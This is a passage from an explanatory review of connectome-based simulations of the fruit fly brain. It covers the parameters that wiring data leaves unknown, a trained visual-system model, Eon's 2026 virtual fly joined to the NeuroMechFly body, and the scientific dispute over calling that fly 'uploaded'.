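| Learning and internal state | One fly at one moment | Fixed connections, no hunger | Recordings before and after training, and in hungry and fed flies |

### The strength of a synapse

Shiu and colleagues fitted W_syn to the feeding response, so an independent check has to come from another circuit, such as the antennal lobe, where smell-sensing neurons connect to projection neurons. *Wiring variations that enable and constrain neural computation in a sensory microcircuit* (2017) reports that an average connection there has about 23 synapses. One spike through it raises the projection neuron's voltage by about 5 mV, or roughly 0.22 mV per synapse, with little variation between trials. In the 2024 model, a spike through 23 synapses raises the voltage by about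 1 mV, or 0.043 mV per synapse.

The model's synapses therefore look about five times too weak, but their effect also depends on the threshold. A model neuron fires after a rise of 7 mV, so 1 mV takes it 14% of the way to firing. If a real projection neuron needs a rise of 25 mV, as in Huang, Wang and colleagues' 2019 brain model, then 5 mV takes it a similar distance, 20% of the way. If it needs only 7 mV, a single spike takes it 71% of the way. Researchers would have to measure strength and threshold in the same type of neuron to tell how far off the model is. The synapse counts also aren't strictly comparable, because the 2017 study counted contacts that each had their own sending site, whereas FlyWire counts every pairing of sending and receiving sites and misses many receiving sites.

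Synapse counts are a reasonable guide for comparing the inputs to a single neuron. Barnes, Bonnéry and Cardona (2022) found in *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* that the number of synapses in a connection accurately predicts their total contact area in a fly larva, and a larger area tends to mean a stronger synapse. A synapse far out on a branch might still have less effect than one closer in. Moreno-Sanchez, Vasserman and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Morphology and synapse topography optimize linear encoding of synapse numbers*, using detailed models of descending neurons that respond to approaching objects. They found that the shape of the branches evens out the effects of individual synapses, so the neuron's response is nearly proportional to the number of active synapses.

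Comparisons between neurons are less reliable. In the lateral horn, a region involved in innate responses to smells, a neuron's response to one input spike depends roughly on the number of synapses divided by the neuron's surface area. By that rule, 20 synapses have about half as much effect on a neuron with twice the area. The 2024 model ignores this difference. The result comes only from acetylcholine synapses in brains removed from flies.

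Modellers have not settled how to handle this. In a conference abstract, Waitzmann, Fritz and colleagues (2025) describe a choice between measuring a connection's strength by its absolute number of synapses and by their share of the receiving neuron's total input. For example, 20 synapses make up 20% of the input to a neuron with 100 input synapses but 0.2% of the input to one with 10,000, so the first connection is 100 times stronger by share even though the absolute numbers are equal. If larger neurons receive proportionally more synapses, using shares would fit the lateral horn recordings better.

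### Receptors and mixed transmitters

Because receptors differ, one neuron can excite some of its targets and inhibit others. The 2024 model can't represent this because it gives each neuron a single sign. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 64 types of visual neuron that instead sets a sign for each connection between two types. The signs are based on gene activity, which indicates both the sender's transmitter and the receiver's receptors. Four of the types had a mix of excitatory and inhibitory connections to their targets.

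Some neurons may also release more than one fast transmitter. Brunet Avalos and Sprecher (2021), in *Single-Cell Transcriptomic Reveals Dual and Multi-Transmitter Use in Neurons Across Metazoans*, looked for active transmitter genes in 7,102 neurons from the brains of fly larvae. They found markers for both GABA and glutamate in 612 neurons. The 2024 model treats both transmitters as inhibitory, so this pairing would cause little error. Another 361 neurons, about 5% of the total, had markers for GABA and acetylcholine, which the model gives opposite signs.

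Most such combinations were less common in adult flies, but the most common one in adults was acetylcholine with glutamate, which also have opposite effects in the model. Gene activity does not prove that a neuron releases both chemicals, so these figures may include neurons that do not.

Electron microscopy captures little of this molecular detail. Zanichelli and colleagues point to expansion microscopy as an alternative. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel, swell it to several times its original size and image it with a light microscope. They can then see synapses and coloured labels for particular proteins in the same sample. A connectome made this way could include receptors as well as wiring.

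### Excitability and neurons that do not spike

Two neurons with identical inputs respond differently if one has a higher threshold. By the 2024 model's equations, a neuron needs about 36 excitatory synapses firing steadily at 100 Hz to reach a threshold 5 mV above rest, and about 73 to reach one 10 mV above rest. The model sets every neuron's threshold 7 mV above rest, which requires about 51. Retuning W_syn can't correct for differences between neurons, because it scales every neuron's requirement by the same factor.

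A neuron's ion channels also affect its firing pattern. Given steady input, a neuron may fire regularly, fire in bursts, or fire a few spikes and then go silent. The leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that Shiu and colleagues used can only fire regularly under steady input.

Lappalainen and colleagues note that many neurons in the early stages of the fly's visual system don't spike. Their voltage controls how much transmitter they release, so even a small change in voltage can affect the next neuron. In the 2024 model, a neuron whose voltage rises by 6 mV has no effect on any other neuron, because it hasn't reached its spiking threshold. Most of FlyWire's neurons serve vision, so the model probably misrepresents many cells this way. This is a serious problem for simulating vision, though it matters little for simulating the taste of sugar.

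### Gap junctions

FlyWire contains only chemical synapses, and Dorkenwald and colleagues say that identifying electrical synapses, or gap junctions, will require higher-resolution images. Modellers can't approximate a gap junction with an excitatory or inhibitory weight, because it pulls the voltages of two neurons toward each other and can therefore raise or lower a neuron's voltage depending on its partner's.

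The clearest example in flies is the giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers an escape jump. According to *Shaking B Mediates Synaptic Coupling* (2016), it contacts two of its output neurons through both electrical and chemical synapses. Those contacts lie in the nerve cord, which FlyWire does not cover. But Shaking-B, the junction protein at these electrical synapses, also helps to connect sound-sensing neurons of the antennae to the giant fibre inside the brain. FlyWire can show only the chemical part of that connection, so a simulation may underestimate how strongly sound drives the giant fibre.

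Gap junctions also affect slower and more complex functions. *The innexin 7 gap junction protein contributes to synchronized activity* (2025) reports that junctions made from the protein innexin 7 help synchronise activity in the antennal lobe. Gap junctions in the mushroom body contribute to visual learning and memory, according to *Gap junction networks in mushroom bodies participate in visual learning and memory* (2016).

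Expansion microscopy offers a way to map gap junctions. In *Rapid reconstruction of neural circuits using tissue expansion and light sheet microscopy* (2022), researchers used an antibody to label innexin 6, one of the fly's eight innexin proteins. Software picked out clusters of the label as possible gap junctions, most prominently in a central brain structure called the fan-shaped body. The label alone does not prove that current flows between two cells, because it can also mark half a junction in a single membrane.

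Even a full map of gap junctions would not show their strength or direction. The review *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* explains that some junctions pass current mainly one way, depending on which innexins each cell contributes. To measure this, an experimenter has to inject current into one cell while recording from the other, then reverse the roles.

### Baseline firing, neuromodulators and hunger

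Many fly neurons fire without any obvious stimulus, but those in the 2024 model do not, so it could not reproduce the effect of Phantom. Background activity also changes how close a neuron is to firing. Under the model's equations, 400 excitatory synapses from partners firing at 5 Hz would hold a neuron 2.75 mV above rest, 40% of the way to its threshold. Background inhibition would move it further from threshold.

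A modeller therefore needs the baseline rates of many cell types together. Calcium imaging, the usual way to watch many neurons at once, shows relative changes in activity but measures firing rate only indirectly. Voltage imaging can resolve single spikes, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that it has progressed from recording hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands.

Neuromodulators can change baseline firing too. Brunet Avalos and Sprecher note that neurons commonly make neuropeptides alongside an ordinary transmitter. A model can therefore get a neuron's fast effect right and still miss a slower one, which may explain its errors with Usnea. Neuropeptides can also diffuse to neurons that share no synapse with the sender, so FlyWire's table of connections does not record their effect.

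Gene activity can indicate which neurons make a neuropeptide and which have receptors for it, but not when a neuron releases the peptide or how far it spreads. Tracking neuromodulators across many neurons is harder than recording electrical activity, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and researchers have done it for only a small part of any brain.

Hunger may be easier to add. Shiu and colleagues found in earlier work that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the neurons they contact, and that thirst similarly adjusts water-sensing neurons. A modeller could crudely imitate hunger by making the sugar-sensing neurons fire faster for the same amount of sugar, but would need recordings from hungry and fed flies to set the size of the increase.

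Learning is harder to model because it requires a rule for how each kind of synapse changes. A single image of a synapse doesn't show how it has changed or how it will change. To find that rule, researchers have to record a connection before and after the fly learns something.

### Shape and separate compartments

Unlike the other items in this list, cell shape is already in FlyWire. Shiu and colleagues chose to leave it out, treating each neuron as a point where all inputs add up. This approximation is good for many small neurons but fails badly for CT1, one of the largest neurons in the fly brain, which spans an entire optic lobe.

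The optic lobe consists of hundreds of repeated columns, each handling one small patch of the visual field. The neuron CT1 has branches in every column, and these work almost independently. Lappalainen and colleagues therefore modeled CT1 as 1,442 separate compartments, one for each of 721 columns in each of two optic lobe layers. In the 2024 model, CT1 is a single unit, so enough input in one corner of the visual field would make it signal across all the columns.

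An intermediate approach may be enough for other neurons. In the lateral horn recordings, some connections, mostly those onto a neuron's output branches, did not fit the general relationship between synapse density and strength. A model with separate compartments for the input and output branches fitted the recordings better. Modellers could divide many FlyWire neurons in the same way, but they would still need recordings to determine how easily current passes between the two compartments.

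### The same wiring can support different activity

These gaps matter more because the same wiring can produce different patterns of activity. Shiu and colleagues cite two well-mapped nervous systems where this happens.

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and related animals. Its connections have been known for decades, yet neuromodulators can change its rhythm without changing the wiring. Gap junctions also contribute to the rhythm. Shiu and colleagues conclude from such work that wiring limits how a circuit can operate but does not determine it.

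The second example is the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists had mapped its roughly 300 neurons by 1986. Researchers made a 2023 atlas of how signals spread through its nervous system by activating neurons one at a time and using calcium imaging to see which others responded. Anatomical connections alone predicted the responses poorly. Shiu and colleagues attribute this to signals that travel outside synapses, which their own model also omits.

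The worm result cannot be compared directly with the fly model's 91% accuracy. The atlas covers pairs of neurons throughout an animal, whereas most of the fly tests measure whether activity reaches one particular motor neuron, in circuits that biologists already understood well. But the worm result is a reason not to assume that the fly model would do as well across the rest of the brain.

Artificial networks show that correct behaviour is not enough to identify a mechanism either. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as remembering a signal or tracking a position. Networks that performed about equally well often solved the same task in very different ways. Harder tasks made their activity more alike but their connection weights less alike. A simulated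 fly could likewise extend its proboscis at the right moment through a different mechanism from a real fly's.

Those networks had adjustable connection weights. When the wiring is known, a modest number of recordings may be enough to determine what it leaves unspecified. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) summarises theoretical work which finds that a fixed wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can determine which one is correct. This is plausible because connected neurons do not vary independently, so each recording also constrains the activity of unrecorded neurons. If the activity of a large network consists of a few broad patterns, the number of recordings needed should depend more on the number of patterns than on the number of neurons.

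Recordings constrain a model less without the wiring, because a network fitted to only some of a circuit's neurons can reproduce their activity through a different mechanism from the real one. Zanichelli and colleagues add that recording neurons alone is often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and that experimenters also need to activate or silence particular cells and measure the effect on others.

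### Predictions from wiring alone

Researchers have nevertheless made some successful predictions from wiring without any fitting. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) studied six types of visual neuron, three called Dm3 and three called TmY, and predicted from the layout of their inputs that they respond to the orientation of lines and edges. Recordings in living flies later confirmed the prediction for the Dm3 neurons, according to *Connectomes*.

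The same review describes a prediction about two types of inhibitory neuron, TuTuA1 and TuTuA2. Each type receives input from one of two channels that detect fly-sized objects and inhibits the other channel, so the wiring suggests a switch that lets one channel suppress the other. The neurons also connect to a group of cells involved in aggression. Experiments then showed that aggressive behaviour depends on this switch.

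Such cases could be exceptional, since researchers are more likely to publish a prediction that works. *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, a 2025 preprint, provides a broader test by comparing predictions with measured visual responses in 91 cell types. The predictions were accurate for some properties, including which orientation a neuron prefers, but surprisingly poor for others, such as the size of the area it responds to.

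The pattern makes sense if a few strong inputs are enough to give a neuron its preferred orientation. The size of its area may depend more on the many weak inputs at the edges, whose contribution depends on synapse strengths and thresholds that the images do not show.

### Training a visual model to find the missing values

Lappalainen and colleagues found a way to estimate unknown values without recording from any neurons. They reasoned that if biologists know what a circuit does, a model with the circuit's wiring could be trained to do the same thing, and training might push the unknown values toward realistic ones. They tested this on the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system, in a model that Eon later used for its virtual fly's vision.

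The wiring came from earlier images of other flies' optic lobes, not from FlyWire. The team combined partial maps into an average column and repeated it 721 times to cover the central visual field of one eye. This produced 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with 1,513,231 connections. None of the neurons spike. The voltage V of neuron i follows an equation of this form:

τ_i dV_i/dt = −(V_i − V_rest,i) + Σ_j w_ij × max(V_j, 0) + external input

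where w_ij = number of synapses from j to i × sign × strength for that pair of cell types

The first term pulls the voltage back to rest. The sum adds the effect of every sending neuron j. Each one releases transmitter in proportion to its voltage when that voltage is above zero, and releases none otherwise. The external input is the light that falls on the light-sensing cells.

All neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a time constant, τ. Each pair of connected types has its own strength per synapse. Ten synapses from one type to another are therefore twice as strong as five, but five synapses between a different pair can be stronger or weaker. The model has 734 free parameters, about 130 for the neurons and about 600 for the synapses. Without the connectome, the team would have had to estimate well over a million.

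The team trained the model on short video clips. A separate small network read the model's activity at each instant and estimated which way each part of the picture was moving. This second network had no memory, so it could not compare one frame with the next, and any information about motion had to come from the fly model. The training software compared each estimate with the true motion and repeatedly adjusted the 734 parameters to reduce the error.

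Because different parameter values might perform equally well, the team trained 50 versions of the model. They then compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies, none of which had been used in training. Biologists already knew whether 32 cell types respond more to light turning on or off. The typical prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32, and the best model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect moving bright and dark edges. Among the errors, the simulated Tm4 cell responded to a small flash of light in the opposite way from the real cell.

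The team then removed parts of the method to see which mattered:

- With the real wiring but random parameter values, the model still predicted well which neurons prefer light and which prefer dark, but it predicted poorly which neurons detect motion and in which direction.
- With training but only a summary of which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly.
- With all excitatory types sharing one set of values and all inhibitory types sharing another, it did about as badly as the model with random values.

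These results help explain the mixed record of the 2024 brain model. Whether a neuron prefers light or dark depends mostly on the signs along its input pathways, much like whether a taste promotes or suppresses feeding. Wiring and signs may be enough to predict both. Motion detection depends on delays and relative strengths, so modeling it requires realistic values for each cell type. The brain model uses one set of constants for all neurons, which is coarser than the grouping that failed in the visual model.

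Even training did not always determine which direction of motion a neuron preferred. T4c, one of the four kinds of T4 neuron, prefers upward motion in living flies. The 50 trained models had identical wiring but fell into three groups: T4c preferred upward motion in one, downward motion in another and no direction in the third. The downward group had the opposite preference to living flies, yet its average error on the video task was less than 0.4% higher than the upward group's (5.316 compared with 5.297).

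The two groups differed in Mi4 and Mi9, neurons that inhibit T4c. In a real fly, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark, but the downward models had these preferences reversed. Selecting models by one measurement, T4c's preference for upward motion, was enough to get both right without recordings of Mi4 or Mi9.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when the method should work, using artificial networks whose true activity they knew. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover each network's activity from its wiring and its task. The median correlation between recovered and true activity was 0.85 when each neuron had 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 when it had 80%. When they added rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density.

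This is encouraging for simulating fly brains because their wiring is sparse. The average FlyWire neuron sends signals to only about 108 of the other 139,254 neurons, or less than 0.1%. But the digit networks were small and simple, and the team knew exactly what task the networks performed.

A whole-brain model has no single task to train on, and it lacks the repeated columns that made the visual model manageable. The central brain has roughly 7,000 cell types, so giving each one a resting voltage and a time constant would take about 14,000 parameters, before counting synapse strengths. The visual model also omits gap junctions and neuromodulators, so training may have distorted other values to compensate.

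### Measuring and fitting the missing values at scale

Since 2025, modellers have begun to fit far more parameters than Lappalainen and colleagues did. *Jaxley* (2025) introduces software that can train models with realistic cell shapes and ion channels. In one demonstration, it adjusted 55,000 channel values and 51,000 synapse strengths to make a network of 64 detailed neurons recognise handwritten digits. This removes a computing obstacle, but the fitted values give no information about real channels because the network learned a task that its neurons never performed in an animal.

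A model of the mouse's visual cortex comes closer to what a fly simulation would need. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) combined wiring from electron microscopy with electrical measurements of the strength of synapses between pairs of neurons and the properties of each cell type. They then trained the model's roughly 67,000 neurons to match recordings from mice watching moving stripes. Training took about six and a half hours on one graphics processor. The trained model also predicted responses to new contrasts and to natural scenes. These are good tests because a model that had only memorised the stripes would fail them.

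Mouse researchers also have wiring and activity data from the same animal. The MICrONS dataset links nearly 12,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex to recordings of their activity while the mouse was alive. Zanichelli and colleagues say such combined datasets are exceptionally rare. They recommend collecting them first for small animals, including the fruit fly, and adding molecular labels.

Nobody can do this for the FlyWire fly, so modellers who use her connectome have to take values from the same cell types in other flies. That should work best in the optic lobes, where each type repeats hundreds of times in nearly identical surroundings, and will be least reliable in the mushroom body, where flies differ most from one another.

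## How Eon joined the brain model to a simulated body in 2026

Eon connected the 2024 brain model, including its gaps, to a simulated body. The company credits the work to Scott Harris, Aarav Sinha, Viktor Toth, Alexis Pomares and Philip Shiu. In the video, invisible taste cues lead the fly to the banana, and imaginary dust that builds up on the way makes it stop to groom.

A program connects the brain model to the simulated body by repeating one cycle about 67 times per simulated second. An event in the virtual world makes certain sensory neurons fire. The brain model runs for 15 ms, the program turns a few of the model's outputs into commands, and the body carries them out for 15 ms. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the next cycle begins. Eon says steps of 15 ms may be too slow for some behaviours.

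### The body

The body is NeuroMechFly, which Pavan Ramdya's laboratory developed at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024) describes the version Eon used. The body has 87 independent joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The physics simulator MuJoCo calculates how the legs push against the ground and how the body moves as a result. The body also has simulated eyes, and odour sensors on its antennae and mouthparts.

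The virtual fly combines data from several animals. Its brain wiring comes from the FlyWire female, but FlyWire's images show only a brain. The body comes from a scan of another fly, and the steps come from a video of a fly walking. The wiring in the visual model comes from still other flies.

### From sugar and dust to sensory neurons

When a leg or the proboscis touches virtual sugar, the program makes the brain model's sugar-sensing neurons fire. The signal then spreads through the connections recorded in the connectome, but Eon chose the firing rate by hand. Too low a rate would barely activate the feeding neuron MN9 and could leave the fly standing on food without eating it. For taste on the legs, FlyWire lacks the sensors and contains at most the ends of their fibres that enter the brain.

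Eon's simulated fly uses taste to find food some distance away, although real flies taste food by touching it. Eon does not explain how it spread the taste cues over the virtual ground. It is also unclear whether the fly uses smell, because Eon writes in its post that it used NeuroMechFly's simulated smell and vision, but later describes smell only as something it could add. If the fly does use smell, the brain model is poorly suited to guiding it, since Asis found that the model responds almost identically to different odours.

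Grooming starts when the dust activates the touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae. In the brain model, these neurons excite the descending neurons for antennal grooming through the circuit that Shiu and colleagues tested in 2024. The dust exists only in the program, so someone had to decide how fast it builds up, how strongly a given amount stimulates the antennae, and how much of it grooming removes.

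The fly's vision uses a second model, which Lappalainen and colleagues trained to detect motion. Wang-Chen and colleagues had already connected this model to NeuroMechFly, which divides the view from each eye into 721 points, one for each column of the visual model. Eon imposes the visual model's predicted activity on the corresponding neurons of the brain model. Eon's post does not give the rule for converting the visual model's graded voltages into spikes.

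So far, vision has little influence on what the fly does, and Eon calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative". An approaching object activates escape-related neurons in the brain model, but Eon has not yet given the body an escape movement. The Carboncopies Foundation says in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the flickering brain on the right of the video shows activity from the visual model. If so, most of the neural activity viewers saw had almost no effect on the fly's behavior.

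### Reading a handful of neurons

The brain model simulates all of FlyWire's roughly 1,300 descending neurons, but the program uses the firing of very few of them. Three of the four commands in the demonstration come from descending neurons, and the fourth, feeding, comes from the motor neuron MN9.

| Neurons read | Command | Source of the movement |
|---|---|---|
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Turn | NeuroMechFly's walking controller, slightly modified |
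| oDN1 | Walk forward | The same walking controller |
| Antennal descending neurons, including aDN1 | Groom the antennae | A controller trained by imitation, according to Eon |
| MN9 | Eat | Eon does not explain; the published NeuroMechFly v2 had no proboscis control |

Eon has also experimented with a few other descending neurons, including the giant fibre. It compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, from which an observer can predict much of what the car will do without simulating the engine. The comparison is partly fair, because activating some descending neurons in living flies reliably produces a particular behaviour. But as Eon acknowledges, those neurons normally work in groups, and some recruit many others. The brain model may reproduce some of that recruitment, but the result is not passed to the simulated body.

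The connectome also does not specify how spikes become movement. If DNa02 fires at 60 Hz on the left and 20 Hz on the right, FlyWire does not show whether the fly should turn five degrees in the next second or fifty. The simulated fly walks past its food if the programmer sets the turn too small, and weaves or circles if it is too large. Eon set these conversions by hand too, and suggests that recordings from descending neurons in behaving flies could replace the guesses.

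The short cycle makes the conversion harder. A neuron firing steadily at 50 Hz produces a spike every 20 ms, so three out of four 15 ms windows contain one spike and the fourth contains none. Its rate, calculated separately for each window, would appear to jump between 67 Hz and zero. The program could average over ten windows for a steadier rate, but the body would then respond partly to activity from 150 ms earlier. Eon does not describe how it handles this.

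Eon also does not explain what makes the fly walk before it detects food, which affects how much of the behavior can be attributed to the connectome. No neuron in the 2024 model fires without input, so an unstimulated fly would stand still, yet Eon describes a fly that wanders until it detects food. Either some sensory cue is always present, or the program stimulates the walking neurons directly.

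It is also unclear what makes the fly stop walking and start grooming. Activity from the antennae might silence oDN1 in the brain model, or a programmer might have written a rule that gives grooming priority over walking. The first would be an interesting result, because the switch between behaviours would come from the wiring.

### How the legs move

NeuroMechFly replaces the ventral nerve cord, which FlyWire lacks, with a much simpler controller. To build it, Wang-Chen and colleagues filmed a fly walking straight along a corridor 12 mm long. They marked its leg joints by hand in 0.3 seconds of video and extracted a step for each pair of legs.

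Six linked oscillators, one per leg, then replay these steps. An oscillator is an equation whose output rises and falls in a regular rhythm, and the links between them keep the legs coordinated. The feet stick to the ground while they bear weight and release when they swing forward. In the version the team used for its more complex tasks, extra rules correct a leg that gets stuck.

This controller takes only two numbers from the brain model, one for each side of the body. Each number sets how quickly and how far the legs on its side move. If the left legs take smaller steps than the right legs, the fly turns left. The brain model can therefore change the fly's speed and direction, but it doesn't set the position of each foot. The fly would walk with much the same gait whatever brain supplied the two numbers.

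Accounts differ on whether Eon trained any of this. Eon says that it slightly modified existing NeuroMechFly controllers, which had been "trained to imitate the walking behavior of the fly". The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, training networks to emulate a walking fly. Alex Wissner-Gross, on the other hand, wrote that the virtual fly was not "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology", in a post quoted by Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*

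Imitation learning adjusts a network until its output resembles recorded behaviour, while reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward. The two overlap when the reward is for moving like the recorded animal. For example, Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how researchers built a virtual fly, which Eon did not use, by training a network to mimic the motions of real flies. Eon's post says that fly's controllers were trained by reinforcement learning. The Transmitter and Eon may therefore be using different names for the same training.

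Neither description matches the walking controller in the NeuroMechFly paper, which replays recorded steps rather than learned ones. Wang-Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning only to train a separate network that set the turning direction in a navigation task. Eon may have used a later controller or trained its own.

Which part Eon trained matters more than the name. If training changed only the leg controllers, the brain model still has the same connections and connection strengths as the 2024 version. If training also changed the link between brain and body, it could have compensated for mistakes in the brain model. Eon says people set the link by hand, which suggests that it trained only the controllers, but outsiders would need the code to check.

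### How much of the behaviour comes from the brain model

In his announcement, as reprinted by Human Progress, Wissner-Gross attributes the fly's behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". At most, this is true of the commands sent to the body, whose controllers produce the movements that make the animation look alive.

Even the commands are hard to attribute to the connectome from the video alone. In the Preserving Hope essay, neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston points out that the result would look much the same if three rules replaced the entire brain model: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

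NeuroMechFly's own demonstrations support this argument. Wang-Chen and colleagues made their virtual fly reach an attractive odour while avoiding two unpleasant ones, without using a connectome. The program compared the odours on the left and right sides of the head, multiplied the differences by fixed weights, and used the result to steer. With a trained network, the same body reached an odour source on rough ground while avoiding an obstacle.

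The Carboncopies Foundation adds that the body can hide a brain model's mistakes. A controller that always produces a well-formed step will turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into plausible walking. The foundation also suspects that the virtual world presents one task at a time, so that only one action makes sense and the brain model never has to choose between actions.

These criticisms are only about what the video can prove. There is separate evidence that the brain model contributes something. Eon uses the feeding and grooming pathways that Shiu and colleagues tested against living flies. The evidence for steering is weaker, because those tests did not cover whether the model turns toward food.

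A better demonstration would give Eon's fly conflicting signals. If the fly found sugar mixed with something bitter, the brain model should reduce MN9's firing, whereas a script with the rule "if sugar, feed" would make the fly eat as usual. Eon says in its post that it can activate bitter-sensing neurons but does not describe such a test.

The loop between the brain model and the simulated body was a smaller step than much of the coverage suggested. In 2024, Wang-Chen and colleagues had already used the connectome-based visual model to make one virtual fly follow another. Eon's advance was to put a model of the whole brain into the loop and get several behaviours from it. Zeleznikow-Johnston writes that nobody in fly neuroscience would have objected if Eon had called its work the first closed loop between connectome-based models of brain and body, but the 2024 work makes that description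 slightly too generous.

### The dispute over "uploaded"

Most of the anger was about the word "uploaded" rather than the engineering. In the 8 March thread, Andregg called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and said Eon was working to give it a rich environment in case it had experiences.

Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a supporter of uploading, made one of the sharpest objections. He had privately advised Eon not to say that it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence, and he said publicly that the company had ignored the advice. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Robin Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted the comment. In a longer statement, Hayworth accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from the researchers who will one day be able to make the claim truthfully.

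Other scientists objected in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said the claim of a real uploaded animal was not credible. Bates wanted Eon to explain its whole approach and compare the virtual fly with real data, using clearly defined measures. "Also, the fly does not fly," Bates added. The published version of NeuroMechFly v2 had no controller for the wings.

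Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because it had the connections but not details such as neurotransmitters or the strength of connections. This slightly overstates the problem, since the brain model includes rough estimates of both, but the objection still partly holds. Nayebi also said that the motor system was not a true upload, and the evidence fully supports that claim.

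Srinivas Turaga, whose laboratory helped build the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Turaga said that without the details, nobody could tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network. An eLife reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a study in which a model of a worm's brain controlled a fly's body, called Eon's use of the term "brain uploading" deceptive.

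When The Verge asked whether the original claim still stood, Andregg said yes, and said the company and its academic collaborators thought the fly was conscious "in a limited sense" because it could smell, see and taste. Those are weak grounds, even if a simulation could be conscious. By Eon's own account, what the fly sees barely affects its behaviour, and the 2024 brain model hardly distinguishes between odours.

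After hearing the scientists' criticisms, Andregg defended the claim differently, saying that the fly was not a perfect replica and that uploading was not "a binary concept" but had different levels. Nobody yet knows how much biological detail an upload needs, and people would want a higher level for themselves than Eon had reached with the fly.

Zeleznikow-Johnston rejects this because saying that someone has uploaded a fly implies that this particular fly now exists in a computer, whereas a model only captures some of what a fly does. If using a connectome is enough for a partial upload, then the 2024 brain model and the visual model were already partial uploads, as would be any simulation with realistic wiring.

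Andregg is right that the fidelity of a simulation comes in degrees. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, define whole-brain emulation as a model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Under that definition, a model with very simple neurons can count as an emulation if it matches the brain's internal activity at the chosen level, but Eon has not published a comparison of that kind for the embodied fly. An upload of a particular animal would also have to preserve what makes it an individual, such as its memories. Nobody recorded the FlyWire fly's behaviour or neural activity before her death, so neither can be compared with the simulation.

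Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, told The Verge that nobody should ever say "uploaded animal", because emulating a brain leaves out the rest of the animal. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, said that Eon might at best have uploaded part of the fly's mind, and so part of the fly.

Within Eon, Shiu took a more modest view than Andregg, telling The Transmitter that it was fair to say the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggesting that it be called a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" fits the evidence better, because engineers usually use "digital twin" for a model of one particular object, such as a jet engine, that they keep updating with measurements from it.

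Some reactions from outside the company were more favorable. The Mindplex article agreed that "uploaded" was overhype but celebrated the attempt for its encouraging early results. Anders Sandberg, an adviser to Eon, looked forward to learning both what works and what fails. Learning from both is a good reason to support the project, but only if Eon publishes the failures as well as the video.

### What Eon has published since

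As of early December 2026, Eon does not appear to have published a methods paper or the code for the loop between the brain model and the body. The Decoder noted in March that Eon's public code, most of it from 2024, covered the brain model but not its new connection to a body. The Transmitter reported that Eon had presented a poster on the virtual fly at the 2025 Society for Neuroscience conference. Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a laboratory at the University of Montreal, told The Verge that a detailed technical report should cover the software, code and simulation environment so that others could reproduce the work.

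One hobbyist tried to reproduce Eon's setup from the March post alone. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes connecting the public brain code to NeuroMechFly in about three days and producing a five-second clip of a fly shuffling forward and turning. This partial copy suggests that joining the components is not very difficult. It cannot confirm Eon's results, because the hobbyist had to choose values for settings that Eon has not disclosed.

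Eon also promised in March to draft a framework for specifying how faithful a brain emulation or upload is, and to ask other researchers for comments. Eon does not appear to have published it either. The framework would help in the argument over the word "uploaded", because Andregg's idea of levels means little until someone defines the levels and says what evidence each one requires.

In September, when newer wiring data had prompted a wave of amateur fly simulations, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reviewed the field in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies" (Mineault, 2026). Most of the new demonstrations whose code was available did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. Some had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, which made the wiring almost irrelevant. Mineault thought that getting a full loop to work with an intact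 connectome was still a research problem. However, the newer data included the ventral nerve cord, which Eon's fly had lacked.

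## What later connectomes and control experiments showed

Eon has not published a comparison between its fly and one with a different or scrambled brain in the same body. About two weeks after the announcement, a University of Washington preprint described a simulated fly that walked convincingly with the wrong brain.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Brunton, Elliott Abe and two colleagues connected a simulated fly body to a model of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, and called the result a "digital sphinx". According to The Transmitter, Eon had approached Brunton and a co-author, John Tuthill, in early 2025 about working together, but no collaboration followed.

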